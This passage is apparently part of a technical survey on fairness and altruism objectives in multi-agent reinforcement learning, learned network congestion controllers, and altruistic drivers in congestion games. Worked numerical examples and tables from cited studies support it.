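In CleanUp, the fair versions collected only slightly more apples in total than the utilitarian ones, and Fair MAPPO seemed to do better than both new methods. The algorithm may not be the only reason the threefold gap from the earlier experiment disappeared, because episodes were also longer, at 500 steps. But the result supports the view that the earlier gap came mostly from poor learning and would not appear in every comparison with the utilitarian sum.

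In Harvest, the fair versions picked slightly more apples than the utilitarian ones and distributed them more equally. Apples generally lasted until the end of the episode. Higher values of α mostly led to more equal outcomes in both games, with little or no reduction in the total. None of these comparisons includes selfish learners, so they don't show whether each player earned at least as much as it would have by pursuing its own payoff.

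Unlike Fair MAPPO, the idealised version of the new method comes with a proof that the index never falls from one round of updates to the next and that the policies approach equilibria in which no player can raise the index by changing its policy alone. The proof assumes that rewards are positive and bounded and that players can see the whole state of the game, which they rarely can in practice. It also doesn't rule out poor equilibria. For example, two players that maximise the product of their payoffs can remain at mutual defection.

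Training became unstable when α was above 1. With expected payoffs of 2 and 30, an extra apple for the poorer player counts 15 times as much as one for the richer player at α = 1, and about 58 times as much at α = 1.5. If the poorest player learns slowly, its random successes and failures then dominate everyone's training. Xu and colleagues found that smaller updates solved only part of this problem.

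### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Wei and colleagues combine a similar index with extra weight on the player's own payoff. For two players with payoffs x and y, the first player's training reward is

(a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight on its own payoff, between 0 and 1, and ρ sets its dislike of inequality. The exponent ρ corresponds to 1 − α in α-fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted average, as ρ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, and as ρ falls further the lower payoff matters more and more. Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as the value that ignores inequality, but according to the formula this is ρ = 1.

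When a = 0.5, payoffs of 4 and 4 score 4 for every ρ. Payoffs of 9 and 1 score 5 at ρ = 1, 3 as ρ approaches 0, and 1.8 at ρ = −1. An agent that is altruistic but indifferent to inequality (ρ = 1) therefore prefers the unequal outcome, which has the higher total, while an agent with a moderate dislike of inequality prefers the equal one.

The formula uses players' future payoffs, so it gives a player credit for cleaning now if others pick more apples later. The guilt and envy penalties instead compare what players have already received.

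Wei and colleagues report that, in both CleanUp and Harvest, their players earned more in total and shared the earnings more equally than both selfish players and players with guilt and envy. They conclude that the altruistic part encourages players to contribute, while the fairness part leads them to do so mutually. This fits the weakness of each part alone, since an altruist may do all the cleaning for others, and a player that cares only about equality is satisfied when nobody has any apples.

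The formula can also remove the incentive to help, depending on ρ. When ρ is 0 or less, the whole reward is 0 if any player has no apples. Players in CleanUp start without apples, so the reward may give a group little guidance until everyone has begun to harvest.

### When a player's interest conflicts with the group's

A fixed weight on others' payoffs applies even when a player's own interest and the group's coincide. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) presents a method, FCGrad, that instead adjusts the balance between the two interests during training. Each player estimates its own expected payoff and the group's average, then calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction in which a small change to its policy raises that objective fastest.

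If the two gradients are compatible, the player follows a weighted average of them. If they conflict, it raises whichever is lower, its own payoff or the average payoff, but only through changes that leave the other unaffected.

For example, suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. The player's own gradient is (2, −1) and the group's is (0, 1), so they conflict over the second number. If the player earns less than average, FCGrad changes the policy in the direction (2, 0), which removes the part that would harm the group. If the player earns more than average, FCGrad uses the direction (0.4, 0.8), which helps the group and, to a first approximation, leaves the player's own payoff unchanged.

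Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad with four players in fixed starting positions, two of which were closer to the apples. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Training method | CleanUp: Gini | CleanUp: Jain's index | Harvest: Gini | Harvest: Jain's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own payoff | 0.522 | 0.515 | 0.136 | 0.936 |
| Group average | 0.558 | 0.432 | 0.182 | 0.882 |
| Guilt and envy | 0.536 | 0.497 | 0.087 | 0.973 |
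| FCGrad | 0.223 | 0.835 | 0.093 | 0.959 |

In CleanUp, FCGrad matched the average payoff of players trained on the group average, and the player with the lowest payoff did better. In Harvest, FCGrad had the highest average and minimum payoffs. Players with guilt and envy shared most equally in Harvest, but their total harvest was small.

These players also failed to learn effectively in CleanUp, although Hughes and colleagues had found that guilt increased cooperation there. The two experiments differ in the number of players, their starting positions and the learning algorithm. The formula in Kim and Sycara's paper also omits the running totals and compares payoffs directly. If their program did the same, it lacked the feature that had adapted the penalties to long games.

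Kim and Sycara prove that, with small enough steps, neither the player's own payoff nor the group average falls. They also prove that the gap between the two disappears if conflicts keep recurring, which they admit may not happen in practice. But the first proof assumes that only one player's policy changes, so when all players learn at once, one player's update can still lower another's payoff.

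### What the top earner gives up

The CleanUp results show that greater equality can reduce the top earner's reward even when the average doesn't fall. If four players have a Jain's index of 0.432, the top earner must get at least 2.3 times the average. At 0.835, nobody can get more than about 1.8 times the average. Since the averages were similar, the top earner under the group objective must have earned roughly 30% more than anyone did with FCGrad, and possibly much more. Kim and Sycara found that one player monopolised the apples under the group objective while another mainly cleaned.

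However, both methods in this comparison train players for the common good. Selfish players performed poorly in this game, so even the player that loses its monopoly may earn more with FCGrad than it would if everyone were selfish.

The comparison with selfish players can turn out differently in a game where some of them already do well. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, report individual incomes for several training rewards:

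| Training method | Total income | Lowest income | Highest income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own income | 791 | 1 | 202 |
| Guilt and envy | 702 | 2 | 152 |
| Average income | 527 | 2 | 126 |
| Lowest income | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| FEN without its hierarchy | 251 | 23 | 26 |
| FEN | 830 | 79 | 94 |

FEN rewards each agent for both fairness and efficiency and gives it a controller that chooses among four sub-policies. Compared with selfish agents, FEN agents earned 5% more in total, and the lowest income rose from 1 to 79. But the highest income fell from 202 to 94, so the owner of the most successful selfish agent would have good reason to refuse the change.

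The table also separates the effect of the reward from that of the learning method. Without the hierarchy of controller and sub-policies, FEN still produced nearly equal incomes, but total income fell to 251. Agents trained on the lowest income earned less in total than agents acting at random, which earned 84. This is probably because the minimum changes only when the poorest agent's income does, so most agents get almost no information about their own actions.

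### Players with unequal opportunities

In CleanUp, a more equal division of work can also produce more apples, because too few players otherwise clean or harvest. The case for equality is weaker when some players have better opportunities. Kim and Sycara examined this with Unfair Coins, a game in which a green and a red player collect coins of both colours. Players earn 1 for each coin they collect, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. On average, 15 out of 16 coins are green.

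Consider 32 coins, 30 green and 2 red. The total is highest if both players collect only their own colour, but the green player then gets nearly everything. To equalise the payoffs without leaving any coins behind, the red player has to take 7 green coins:

| | Green player | Red player | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each collects its own colour | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Red also takes 7 green coins | 23 − 14 = 9 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 18 |

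Full equality therefore reduces the group's payoff by 44% and the green player's by 70%. FCGrad made the two players' payoffs almost equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.010, and gave the worse-off player more than the other methods did. Players trained on the group average behaved roughly as in the first row. Selfish training also led to very unequal payoffs, but in favour of the red player. Kim and Sycara suggest that the green player learned more slowly because it received so many penalties. The green player would thus get less under FCGrad than under the group objective, but not necessarily less than under selfish training.

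*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) introduces Fair-PPO and tests it on another kind of inequality. In its version of the game Allelopathic Harvest, one group of players prefers red berries and another prefers blue ones. Each group plants and ripens its favourite colour and obstructs the other group. Within each group, half of the players can move every turn and the other half only every second turn. Fair-PPO uses a mixed objective, which adds two fairness penalties with adjustable weights to the usual training objective. The aim is for players to learn fairer strategies than they do from ordinary training.

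Some loss of efficiency is likely in such a game. If a fast player gathers 10 berries and a slow one gathers 5, the fast player can equalise their payoffs by gathering only 5, but the total then falls from 15 to 10. It would be better for the fast player to spend some of its time planting berries within the slow player's reach. If both then gathered 7, the total would fall only to 14, but the fast player would still have 3 fewer berries than it started with in the unequal case.

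## Network traffic and shared workloads trained for fairness

When several computers send data over the same link, each one sets its own speed using a program called a congestion controller. If together they send more than the link can carry, packets of data wait in a queue, and once the queue is full, the link drops new arrivals. A controller cannot observe the other senders, so it adjusts its speed based on the delay and loss of its own packets. A sender's payoff is mainly its throughput, the amount of data it gets across per second, minus penalties for delay and loss.

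Hand-written controllers such as CUBIC, the default in many operating systems, slow down when packets go missing and then speed up again. Aurora, a learned controller from 2019, instead trains on the reward

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

which includes nothing about other senders. Liao, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, put several Aurora flows, or streams of data, on a link of 80 megabits per second (Mbps). Aurora was so aggressive that it left other flows no bandwidth.

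### Astraea's reward

Liao and colleagues then built Astraea, which gives every flow on a link the same training reward. It adds up five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughput | Total throughput of all flows, as a share of the link's capacity | +0.1 |
| Delay | Average delay above a tolerated level, times the sending rate | −0.02 |
| Loss | Lost data relative to throughput, averaged over flows | −1 |
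| Unevenness | Standard deviation of the flows' throughputs, divided by their total | −0.02 |
| Instability | How much each flow's throughput fluctuates, averaged over flows | −0.01 |

A flow's own throughput counts only as part of the total, so several group measures, not just a fairness index, fully replace the individual payoff.

The weights determine how the reward trades off fairness against use of the link. If two flows get 60 and 40 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link, the unevenness is 0.10 and lowers the reward by 0.002, as much as leaving 2% of the link unused. If one flow takes everything, the unevenness is 0.5 and lowers the reward as much as leaving 10% unused. Other things equal, the reward is therefore higher when one flow fills the link than when two flows evenly split less than 90% of it.

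Liao and colleagues chose not to train with Jain's index because it changes little when flows are already nearly equal. Moving from a 50/50 split to 60/40 lowers it by only 0.038. They report a change of 0.19 in their own measure for the same shift, although their printed formula gives 0.10. Jain's index depends on the square of the spread, so the incentive to close a gap weakens as the gap shrinks. At 51/49, the index has fallen by just 0.0004, while their printed formula still gives an unevenness of 0.01.

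### Learning fairness from local data

In training, two to five flows share an emulated link, and a central program collects data from all of them. Like the auction bidders' algorithm, Astraea uses an actor and a critic. The critic receives data about the whole link, including its capacity, the number of flows, and the highest and lowest throughput. The actor receives only its own flow's throughput, delay and losses. A deployed sender needs only the actor, so it can run without information about other flows.

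The actor can still share bandwidth fairly because it learns to slow down at a higher delay when its throughput is low. Flows in the same queue experience the same queuing delay. Suppose a fast flow slows down once the delay exceeds 50 milliseconds, and a slow flow only once it exceeds 60. At 55 milliseconds, the fast flow slows down and the slow one uses the freed bandwidth, until their throughputs are equal.

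In the main test, three flows started 40 seconds apart on a 100 Mbps link. Jain's index averaged 0.991 over the periods with at least two active flows. The table compares Astraea with two earlier learned controllers: Orca, which builds on CUBIC, and Vivace, which keeps trying slightly higher and lower speeds. The last column comes from a separate test with a single flow between continents.

| Controller | Time to reach a fair share | Fluctuation afterwards | Intercontinental throughput |
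| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astraea | 0.41 s | 2.1 Mbps | 732 Mbps |
| Orca | 1.50 s | 5.5 Mbps | 236 Mbps |
| Vivace | 3.44 s | 6.0 Mbps | 459 Mbps |

Copa, a hand-written controller, reached a fair share about as quickly as Astraea but fluctuated more. BBR, Google's hand-written controller, had higher throughput than Astraea between continents, but 1.4 times the latency. Astraea's delays were slightly longer than Vivace's in emulated tests.

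These results don't show how much the unevenness term contributed. Astraea also differs from the other controllers by training several flows together, and Liao and colleagues report no version with the term removed. They found that Jain's index stayed high for weights from 0.05 to 0.35, but they list a weight of 0.02 in their settings.

Not every sender can gain throughput, because a flow on a full link can gain only what other flows lose. A flow that would have kept the whole link under Aurora gets only a third of it under fairness training when two others arrive. Its owner might still accept the change, since their next flow may be the one that arrives late.

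### Links outside the training range

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, found a flaw in the original tests of Astraea. The code that Liao and colleagues published turns on fair queuing in the emulated links, so the links themselves serve the flows in turn and even out their shares. Without fair queuing, Mazilu and colleagues found Astraea's convergence very good but not exceptional.

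They also ran two Astraea flows on a 100 Mbps link at different round-trip times, the time it takes to send a packet and receive its acknowledgement. The flows shared the link evenly between 10 and 140 milliseconds, the range used in Astraea's training, but less evenly between 160 and 200. Liao and colleagues had reported a Jain's index above 0.95 even at 200 milliseconds. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because with two flows an index of 0.95 is possible even when one gets only 63% of the other's throughput.

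Fairness learned in training can also fail to carry over to faster links. Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, trained Astraea on links of up to 100 Mbps and found that it shared bandwidth poorly at 350 Mbps. They explain that Astraea needs a flow's throughput to determine whether the flow should give up bandwidth, but on a faster link throughput takes values that were absent from training. When they removed throughput from the inputs, Astraea could hardly learn to share.

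Their new controller, Jury, takes fairness out of the learned part. Its neural network sees only changes in delay and loss, which are roughly the same for all flows in a queue, and produces a range of possible adjustments with midpoint μ and radius δ. A fixed formula then picks the adjustment:

μ + (1 − 2 × share of the link) × δ.

With μ at 0 and δ at 0.5, a flow with 80% of the link gets −0.3 and slows down, while a flow with 20% gets +0.3 and speeds up. Each flow estimates its share by changing its sending rate and measuring how much its throughput changes. On a full link, sending 10% faster raises throughput by 7.8% for a flow with a 20% share, but by only 1.9% for a flow with an 80% share.

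Jury's training reward uses the flow's own share, delay and loss, without comparing them with those of other flows. Jury therefore achieves fairness by restricting what a self-interested learner can do. Across links of 20 to 400 Mbps, it averaged a Jain's index of 0.94, the highest of the controllers tested, although it was trained only on links of 20 to 100 Mbps.

An even split is also less useful if the flows leave much of the link unused. In 2026, Mazilu, Valentine and colleagues tested controllers on emulated satellite paths, where delays change constantly as the satellites move (*An Experimental Study of Congestion Control in LEO Satellite Networks*). A single Astraea flow used between 44% and 79% of the available bandwidth, compared with about 90% or more for the latest version of BBR. On one path between Seattle and New York, two Astraea flows shared the bandwidth more evenly than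 those of any other controller, but a single flow used only 66% of it.

### Beside traffic with other objectives

On the internet, an Astraea flow will mostly compete with traffic that does not share its objective. Liao and colleagues ran one flow of each controller beside one to ten CUBIC flows. Aurora and BBR got 10 to 60 times as much throughput as the average CUBIC flow, whereas they judged Astraea's ratio acceptable. In a later test by Tian and colleagues, Jury got less than a competing CUBIC flow and Astraea got less than Jury, even though training had included CUBIC flows. This makes sense because CUBIC keeps filling the queue until packets are lost, while Astraea backs off when the delay rises. Astraea's restraint benefits its competitors, just as a firm that alone stops maximising profit benefits its rivals. Tian and colleagues guarantee fair shares only among Jury flows.

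Mbrice and Liu (2026) changed only one of two competing senders in *Fair-Aurora*. They tried a penalty for exceeding an estimated fair share, extra information about competing flows, and a fourfold penalty for packet loss. The evidence is weak because it comes from a course project that used a simplified simulator and trained each variant only once, but few other experiments isolate the effect of a single agent adopting a change. Throughputs are in Mbps.

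| Change to one sender | Its throughput and that of an unmodified Aurora rival | Jain's index with that rival | Its throughput and that of a CUBIC rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | not given | 0.901 | 3.03 and 0.32 |
| Penalty for exceeding a fair share | 2.3 and 1.3 | 0.876 | 3.24 and 0.25 |
| Extra information | 2.3 and 1.2 | 0.863 | 3.17 and 0.28 |
| Fourfold loss penalty | 1.3 and 2.2 | 0.873 | 2.35 and 0.45 |

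None of the changes made the two Aurora senders share bandwidth more equally than they did unmodified. The table shows the fair-share penalty at its best setting. When the penalty was two and a half times as strong, the modified sender took 3.1 Mbps and the other sender got 0.4 Mbps. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the modified sender had learned to take bandwidth before the other one started, and then kept it.

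When the modified sender shared a link with CUBIC, the fair-share penalty made the imbalance worse, and only the loss penalty reduced it. With the loss penalty, the modified sender's throughput fell by 0.68 Mbps, but CUBIC's rose by just 0.13 Mbps, so total throughput fell by 16%. CUBIC probably could not have used much more bandwidth. Even when it competed with unmodified Aurora, its throughput was on average only 24% lower than when it ran alone, which suggests that the large gap between the two came mostly from CUBIC's poor performance on these links.

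### Sharing a radio channel

When two senders on a radio channel transmit in the same time slot, both lose their packets. Suppose one sender follows a fixed rule of transmitting in a random 30% of slots, while a learner chooses the share p of slots in which it transmits. The learner's throughput, in packets per slot, is 0.7p and the other sender's is 0.3(1 − p).

| Learner's objective | Best p | Learner's throughput | Other sender's throughput | Total |
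| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own throughput | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Utilitarian sum | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| α-fairness, α = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| α-fairness, α = 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

A learner that maximises total throughput shuts the other sender out, as a selfish learner does, because it uses each slot more reliably. A learner trained for proportional fairness gives up half its throughput, and the other sender gains less than half of what the learner loses.

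Most indices are not sums of step-by-step rewards, and applying the α-fair formula slot by slot doesn't solve this problem. At α = 0.5, the index is twice the sum of the square roots of the throughputs. A slot delivers one packet or none, so every delivered packet earns a reward of 2, whoever sent it. The sum of these rewards depends only on the number of packets delivered, so the learner would transmit all the time, although the index of long-run throughputs is highest at p = 0.7. With logarithms, the calculation fails because a sender that delivers nothing in a slot contributes minus infinity.

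One remedy is to keep a separate estimate of future throughput for each sender. Throughput is a sum over slots, so the algorithm can learn each estimate in the usual way. It applies the index only when it chooses an action. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 and 0.1 if the learner transmits now, and 0.4 and 0.4 if it waits. The sum is higher for transmitting (0.9 against 0.8), but the product is higher for waiting (0.16 against 0.08). The learner must detect when the other sender's packets arrive. Like Fan and colleagues' learner, it also needs a record of past throughput.

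The algorithm can instead divide each packet's reward by its sender's average throughput so far, raised to the power α, much as Xu and colleagues' players in CleanUp divide by expected payoffs.

### A floor instead of a weight

In *The Optimization Trilemma*, Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026) consider households that share the burden of avoiding power grid overload by scheduling their appliances. The paper gives separate weights to the grid's inefficiency, the households' average discomfort and how unfairly that discomfort is distributed. It warns that households with too much discomfort may drop out. The households optimise plans and do not learn from rewards, but the designer still has to choose the weights.

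A constraint replaces the choice of a weight with the choice of a minimum level of fairness. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, tested this with three agents in a simulated hospital. The agents fetch equipment, give chest compressions and deliver rescue breaths, and they all receive the same reward for each completed step. A constraint requires Jain's index of their workloads, the number of tasks each has completed, to stay above a threshold τ. To enforce it, the algorithm subtracts

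λ(τ − Jain's index)

from the task reward. The multiplier λ starts at 0, rises while the index is below the threshold and falls while it is above, within limits of 0 and 20. A shortfall of 0.4 raises λ by 0.004 per step.

| Method | Final λ | Task success | Jain's index of workloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 0 | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 10 | 10 | 87% | 0.43 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 30 | 30 | 90% | 0.47 |
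| Constraint, τ = 0.55 | 3.6 | 93% | 0.60 |
| Constraint, τ = 0.65 | 5.6 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Constraint, τ = 0.75 | 7.4 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Constraint, τ = 0.85 | 20 | 86% | 0.93 |

An index of one third means one agent does all the work. Every version with a fairness term completed the task more often than the version without one, though raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.85 reduced the success rate from 93% to 86%. The agents have no individual payoffs, so no agent loses income when another takes over a task.

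Ekpo and colleagues report that the agents met the constraint 99–100% of the time, but this can't refer to the index in the table, because the average index is below the threshold at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75. At 0.85, the multiplier ended at its upper limit in all five runs, so the penalty was in effect fixed at 20 by the end. Yet fixed penalties of 10 and 30 produced an index below 0.5. The gradual rise of the multiplier may explain the difference, or the fixed-penalty methods may differ in some other way. A run with the same formula and λ fixed at 20 would help distinguish these explanations.

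Even a high threshold permits considerable inequality. Workloads of 3, 2 and 1 have a Jain index of 0.857, so they meet a threshold of 0.85 even though one agent does three times as much work as another. The constraint also counts every task as equally demanding and does not prevent the same agent from doing the most work every time.

### Which agent is disadvantaged

Jain's index is the same whichever agent is worse off. In Mbrice and Liu's experiment, the fair-share penalty and the loss penalty produced almost identical values, 0.876 and 0.873, but the modified sender got the larger share in one case and the smaller in the other. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, object to single indices for this reason. They propose a tolerance band around the average, and record for each agent how far it falls outside:

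excess = max(0, |payoff − average| − band × average).

Consider two ways of sharing 50 units among five agents, with a band of 30%, so that payoffs from 7 to 13 are acceptable.

| Payoffs | Jain's index | Agents outside the band | Minimum reallocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13, 11, 10, 9, 7 | 0.962 | none | 0 |
| 11, 11, 11, 11, 6 | 0.962 | the last, by 1 | 0.8 |

The last column gives their summary measure, the smallest amount of excess that must move between agents to give them all the same excess. In training, a multiplier like Ekpo and colleagues' keeps the expected value of this measure below a set limit while the agents maximise their total payoff. Nguyen and colleagues report that in two cooperative games this constraint reduced the measure more than constraints on other indices did, at a similar total payoff. The comparison favours their method because it trains on the same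 measure used to judge the results.

The individual excesses identify the disadvantaged agent, but the summary measure has a serious flaw. It is 0 whenever all agents have the same excess, even if some are far above the average and others far below. With payoffs of 20, 20, 0 and 0, every agent is 7 outside the band, so the measure is 0. If an agent with 20 gives 10 to an agent with 0, the payoffs become 20, 10, 10 and 0, and the measure rises to 7. This contradicts Nguyen and colleagues' claim that such transfers never raise it. With only two agents, the measure is always 0 because both are equally far from their average.

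Nguyen and colleagues suggest calculating the measure separately for agents above and below the average when it matters which side they are on. In the example, the value for agents above the average then falls from 7 to 5.25 after the transfer, as it should. A designer could also limit each agent's excess, which would protect every agent without combining their values into one number.

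## Road users: a changed objective compared with a toll

A driver who takes a busy road slows everyone else on it, much as a sender that speeds up delays the other flows on a link. For roads, a well-known alternative to changing the driver's objective is to charge a toll. The standard example for comparing the two comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. A very large number of drivers travel between two towns. A wide road always takes one hour, and a narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Each driver's payoff is minus its travel time, plus any money it receives and minus any it pays.

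Selfish drivers all take the narrow road, because it never takes longer than the wide one. With everyone on it, the trip takes an hour. If a share x of drivers takes the narrow road, the average travel time is (1 − x) + x² hours. This is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when half the drivers use each road.

### Drivers who count each other's time

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, uses the standard cost for a fully altruistic driver (w = 1). The driver adds to its own travel time the delay that it causes to others on the same road. If a road takes ℓ(x) hours, this comes to

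ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x),

where ℓ′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. For the narrow road this is x + x = 2x, and for the wide road it is 1. Altruists therefore use the narrow road only until 2x reaches 1, which is the even split. Half the drivers still travel for an hour, the others travel for half an hour, and nobody is slower than before.

The result for each driver depends on how many others have changed:

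| Share of altruists | Share of traffic on the narrow road | Altruists' average time | Selfish drivers' time | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |

When up to half the drivers are altruists, the selfish drivers get the entire gain. An altruist is no worse off than when everyone was selfish, because the wide road still takes an hour. But it could save up to half an hour by becoming selfish again. A firm that was the only one to maximise the sum of profits did much worse than an altruistic driver, because it lost its whole market.

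Drivers can also achieve most of the gain without full altruism. If they all have the same weight w, the narrow road carries 1/(1 + w) of the traffic. At w = 0.5 the average time is 0.78 hours, which achieves 89% of the possible improvement.

### The same flow with a toll

A toll equal to x·ℓ′(x) makes a selfish driver face the same cost as an altruist. At the even split, drivers dislike this toll as much as half an hour of travel. The narrow road's total cost is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as the wide road's, so selfish drivers have no reason to switch roads.

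The toll and the altruistic objective produce the same traffic but distribute the gain differently. Figures below are in hours or their equivalent in money.

| | Cost to a driver on the wide road | Cost to a driver on the narrow road | Toll office's income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish drivers, no toll | – | 1 | 0 |
| Altruistic drivers | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toll of 0.5 on the narrow road | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
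| The same toll, shared out equally | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Payment of 0.5 for using the wide road | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

If the toll office keeps the money, every driver is as badly off as before, and the office gets the whole gain. If it refunds the money equally to all drivers, each gains a quarter of an hour. The refund must not depend on the road a driver takes, because repaying only those on the narrow road would cancel the toll. With the refund, the toll is also fairer than altruism, which leaves half the drivers with twice the travel time of the others.

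A toll also keeps selfish drivers from gaining by other people's restraint. But the designer has to know how drivers weigh money against time. If they mind the charge only half as much as expected, three quarters of them take the narrow road and the average time is 0.81 hours instead of 0.75. Brown points out that tolls guarantee the best flow only if all drivers weigh time and money in the same known way. If some drivers ignore tolls, the result can be considerably worse than with no toll.

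### When some altruists make traffic worse

Partial altruism can do the same damage when drivers have access to different roads. Suppose half the drivers live in the north and half in the south. Both groups can use a central road that takes 20x minutes. Northerners can instead use a road that always takes 19 minutes, and southerners can use one that always takes 11.

If everyone is selfish, all the northerners and a few southerners take the central road, and every trip takes 11 minutes. If the northerners become altruists, they also count the delay they cause others. With half the traffic on the central road, a driver there spends 10 minutes and adds 10 minutes in total to the other drivers' trips. An altruist counts this as 20 minutes and takes the 19-minute road instead. The southerners then move onto the central road, which takes them 10 minutes. Each southerner saves one minute, each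 northerner loses eight, and the average trip rises from 11 minutes to 14.5.

The altruists go wrong because they treat the other drivers' routes as fixed. They leave the central road to spare others a delay, but the southerners take the space they free up, just as a selfish firm expands when its altruistic rival cuts output.

Brown proves that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers can have up to 1.5 times the total delay of all-selfish drivers. This worst case occurs when half the drivers are altruists. With 10% altruists, the limit is 1.1. The limit is higher when travel times rise more steeply. For an even mixture, it is 3 if they rise with the fourth power of traffic. If all drivers are altruists, total delay is always as low as possible.

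*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that, in networks of the same kind, adding altruists never raises total delay if both groups can use the same routes and no route through the network is closed to them. The second condition rules out Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone slower. In the example, opening all three roads to everyone would bring the altruists' time to 11 minutes and the selfish drivers' to 10, so the average would fall from 11 to 10.5. The proof also implies that selfish drivers' travel time never rises as others become altruistic, but it doesn't imply the same for the altruists.

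### A few drivers instead of many

Economists and computer scientists measure the harm of selfishness with the price of anarchy. For drivers, this is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total travel time. In Pigou's example it is 1/0.75, or 4/3, the highest possible value with linear delays and very many drivers. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) cites a proof that the price of anarchy for many small drivers falls as they become more altruistic. The example with northerners and southerners shows that this can't hold for every mixture of altruists and selfish drivers.

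When there are only a few drivers, altruism can raise the price of anarchy even if all of them are equally altruistic. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) describes a game with three drivers and six roads. The travel time on each of the three main roads is 2 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, and on each of the three side roads it is 1 minute multiplied by that number. Each driver can choose a short route of one main road and one side road, or a long route of two main roads and one side road.

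If all three take their short routes, nobody shares a road. Each trip takes 3 minutes, and the total is 9. If all three take their long routes, each main road carries two drivers, so each trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes, and the total is 27. Suppose one driver now switches to its short route:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver that switches | 9 | 8 |
| Driver whose roads it joins | 9 | 10 |
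| Remaining driver | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 27 | 27 |

A selfish driver switches because it saves a minute. The others then also gain by switching, until the total falls to 9. A fully altruistic driver has no reason to switch first, because switching alone doesn't lower the total. Three altruistic drivers can therefore remain at three times the lowest total, even though they all want to minimise it. Similarly, two players who maximise the same product can remain at mutual defection.

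The altruists are only just willing to stay here, but a small change makes the bad outcome more stable. If the main roads take 1.9 minutes per driver instead of 2, a switch raises the total from 25.8 to 25.9. Drivers with w above 0.9 then strictly prefer to stay, even though the best total is 8.7.

For linear delays in general, the price of anarchy is

(5 + 4w)/(2 + w)

when all drivers have the same altruism weight. It rises from 2.5 for selfish drivers to 2.8 at w = 0.5 and 3 at w = 1. Chen and colleagues credit the bound to Caragiannis and colleagues (2010), and their own example, with main-road delays of 1 + w per driver, reaches it at every weight. They also show that the bound covers the average result of learning programs that never settle, as long as each program's regret on its altruistic objective shrinks towards zero. If the weights differ, the known bound is looser. It reaches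 7 for a mixture of fully selfish and fully altruistic drivers, though actual networks may never be that bad.

Altruism also improves the best equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that the cost of this equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the optimum, so at w = 1 at least one equilibrium is optimal. Altruists are less tempted to leave a good outcome, but they are also less willing to leave a bad one if the first move away from it hurts somebody else.

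The worst case changes with altruism in different ways for different types of game:

| Type of game | Price of anarchy at w = 0 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routes that combine several roads, linear delays | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| One road per driver, all roads open to all, linear delays | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost sharing among ten players | 10 | 20 | no limit |

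In utility games, such as choosing sites for facilities, each player earns at least what it adds to the group's welfare. In cost-sharing games, players split the cost of whatever they use together. Suppose ten players share a building that costs 20 when another would cost only 1. A player that moves alone pays 1 instead of 2, but the other nine then pay 2 more between them. At w = 0.5, that increase cancels the mover's gain, so all ten can stay in the expensive building.

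Altruism helps when each driver chooses one road from the same set. If half the drivers are fully altruistic and half are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most 1.2. But this applies only when drivers settle on particular roads. If ten drivers each choose among ten identical roads at random, their expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if each takes a different road, and no driver, altruistic or selfish, can do better by changing alone.

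### How much altruism a game requires

The price of anarchy measures how bad an equilibrium can be. Apt and Schäfer's *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* instead measures how much altruism would make a good outcome stable. It adds a share s of the group's total to each player's payoff and defines the selfishness level as the smallest s at which some outcome with the highest total is an equilibrium. This s corresponds to an altruism weight of w = s/(1 + s).

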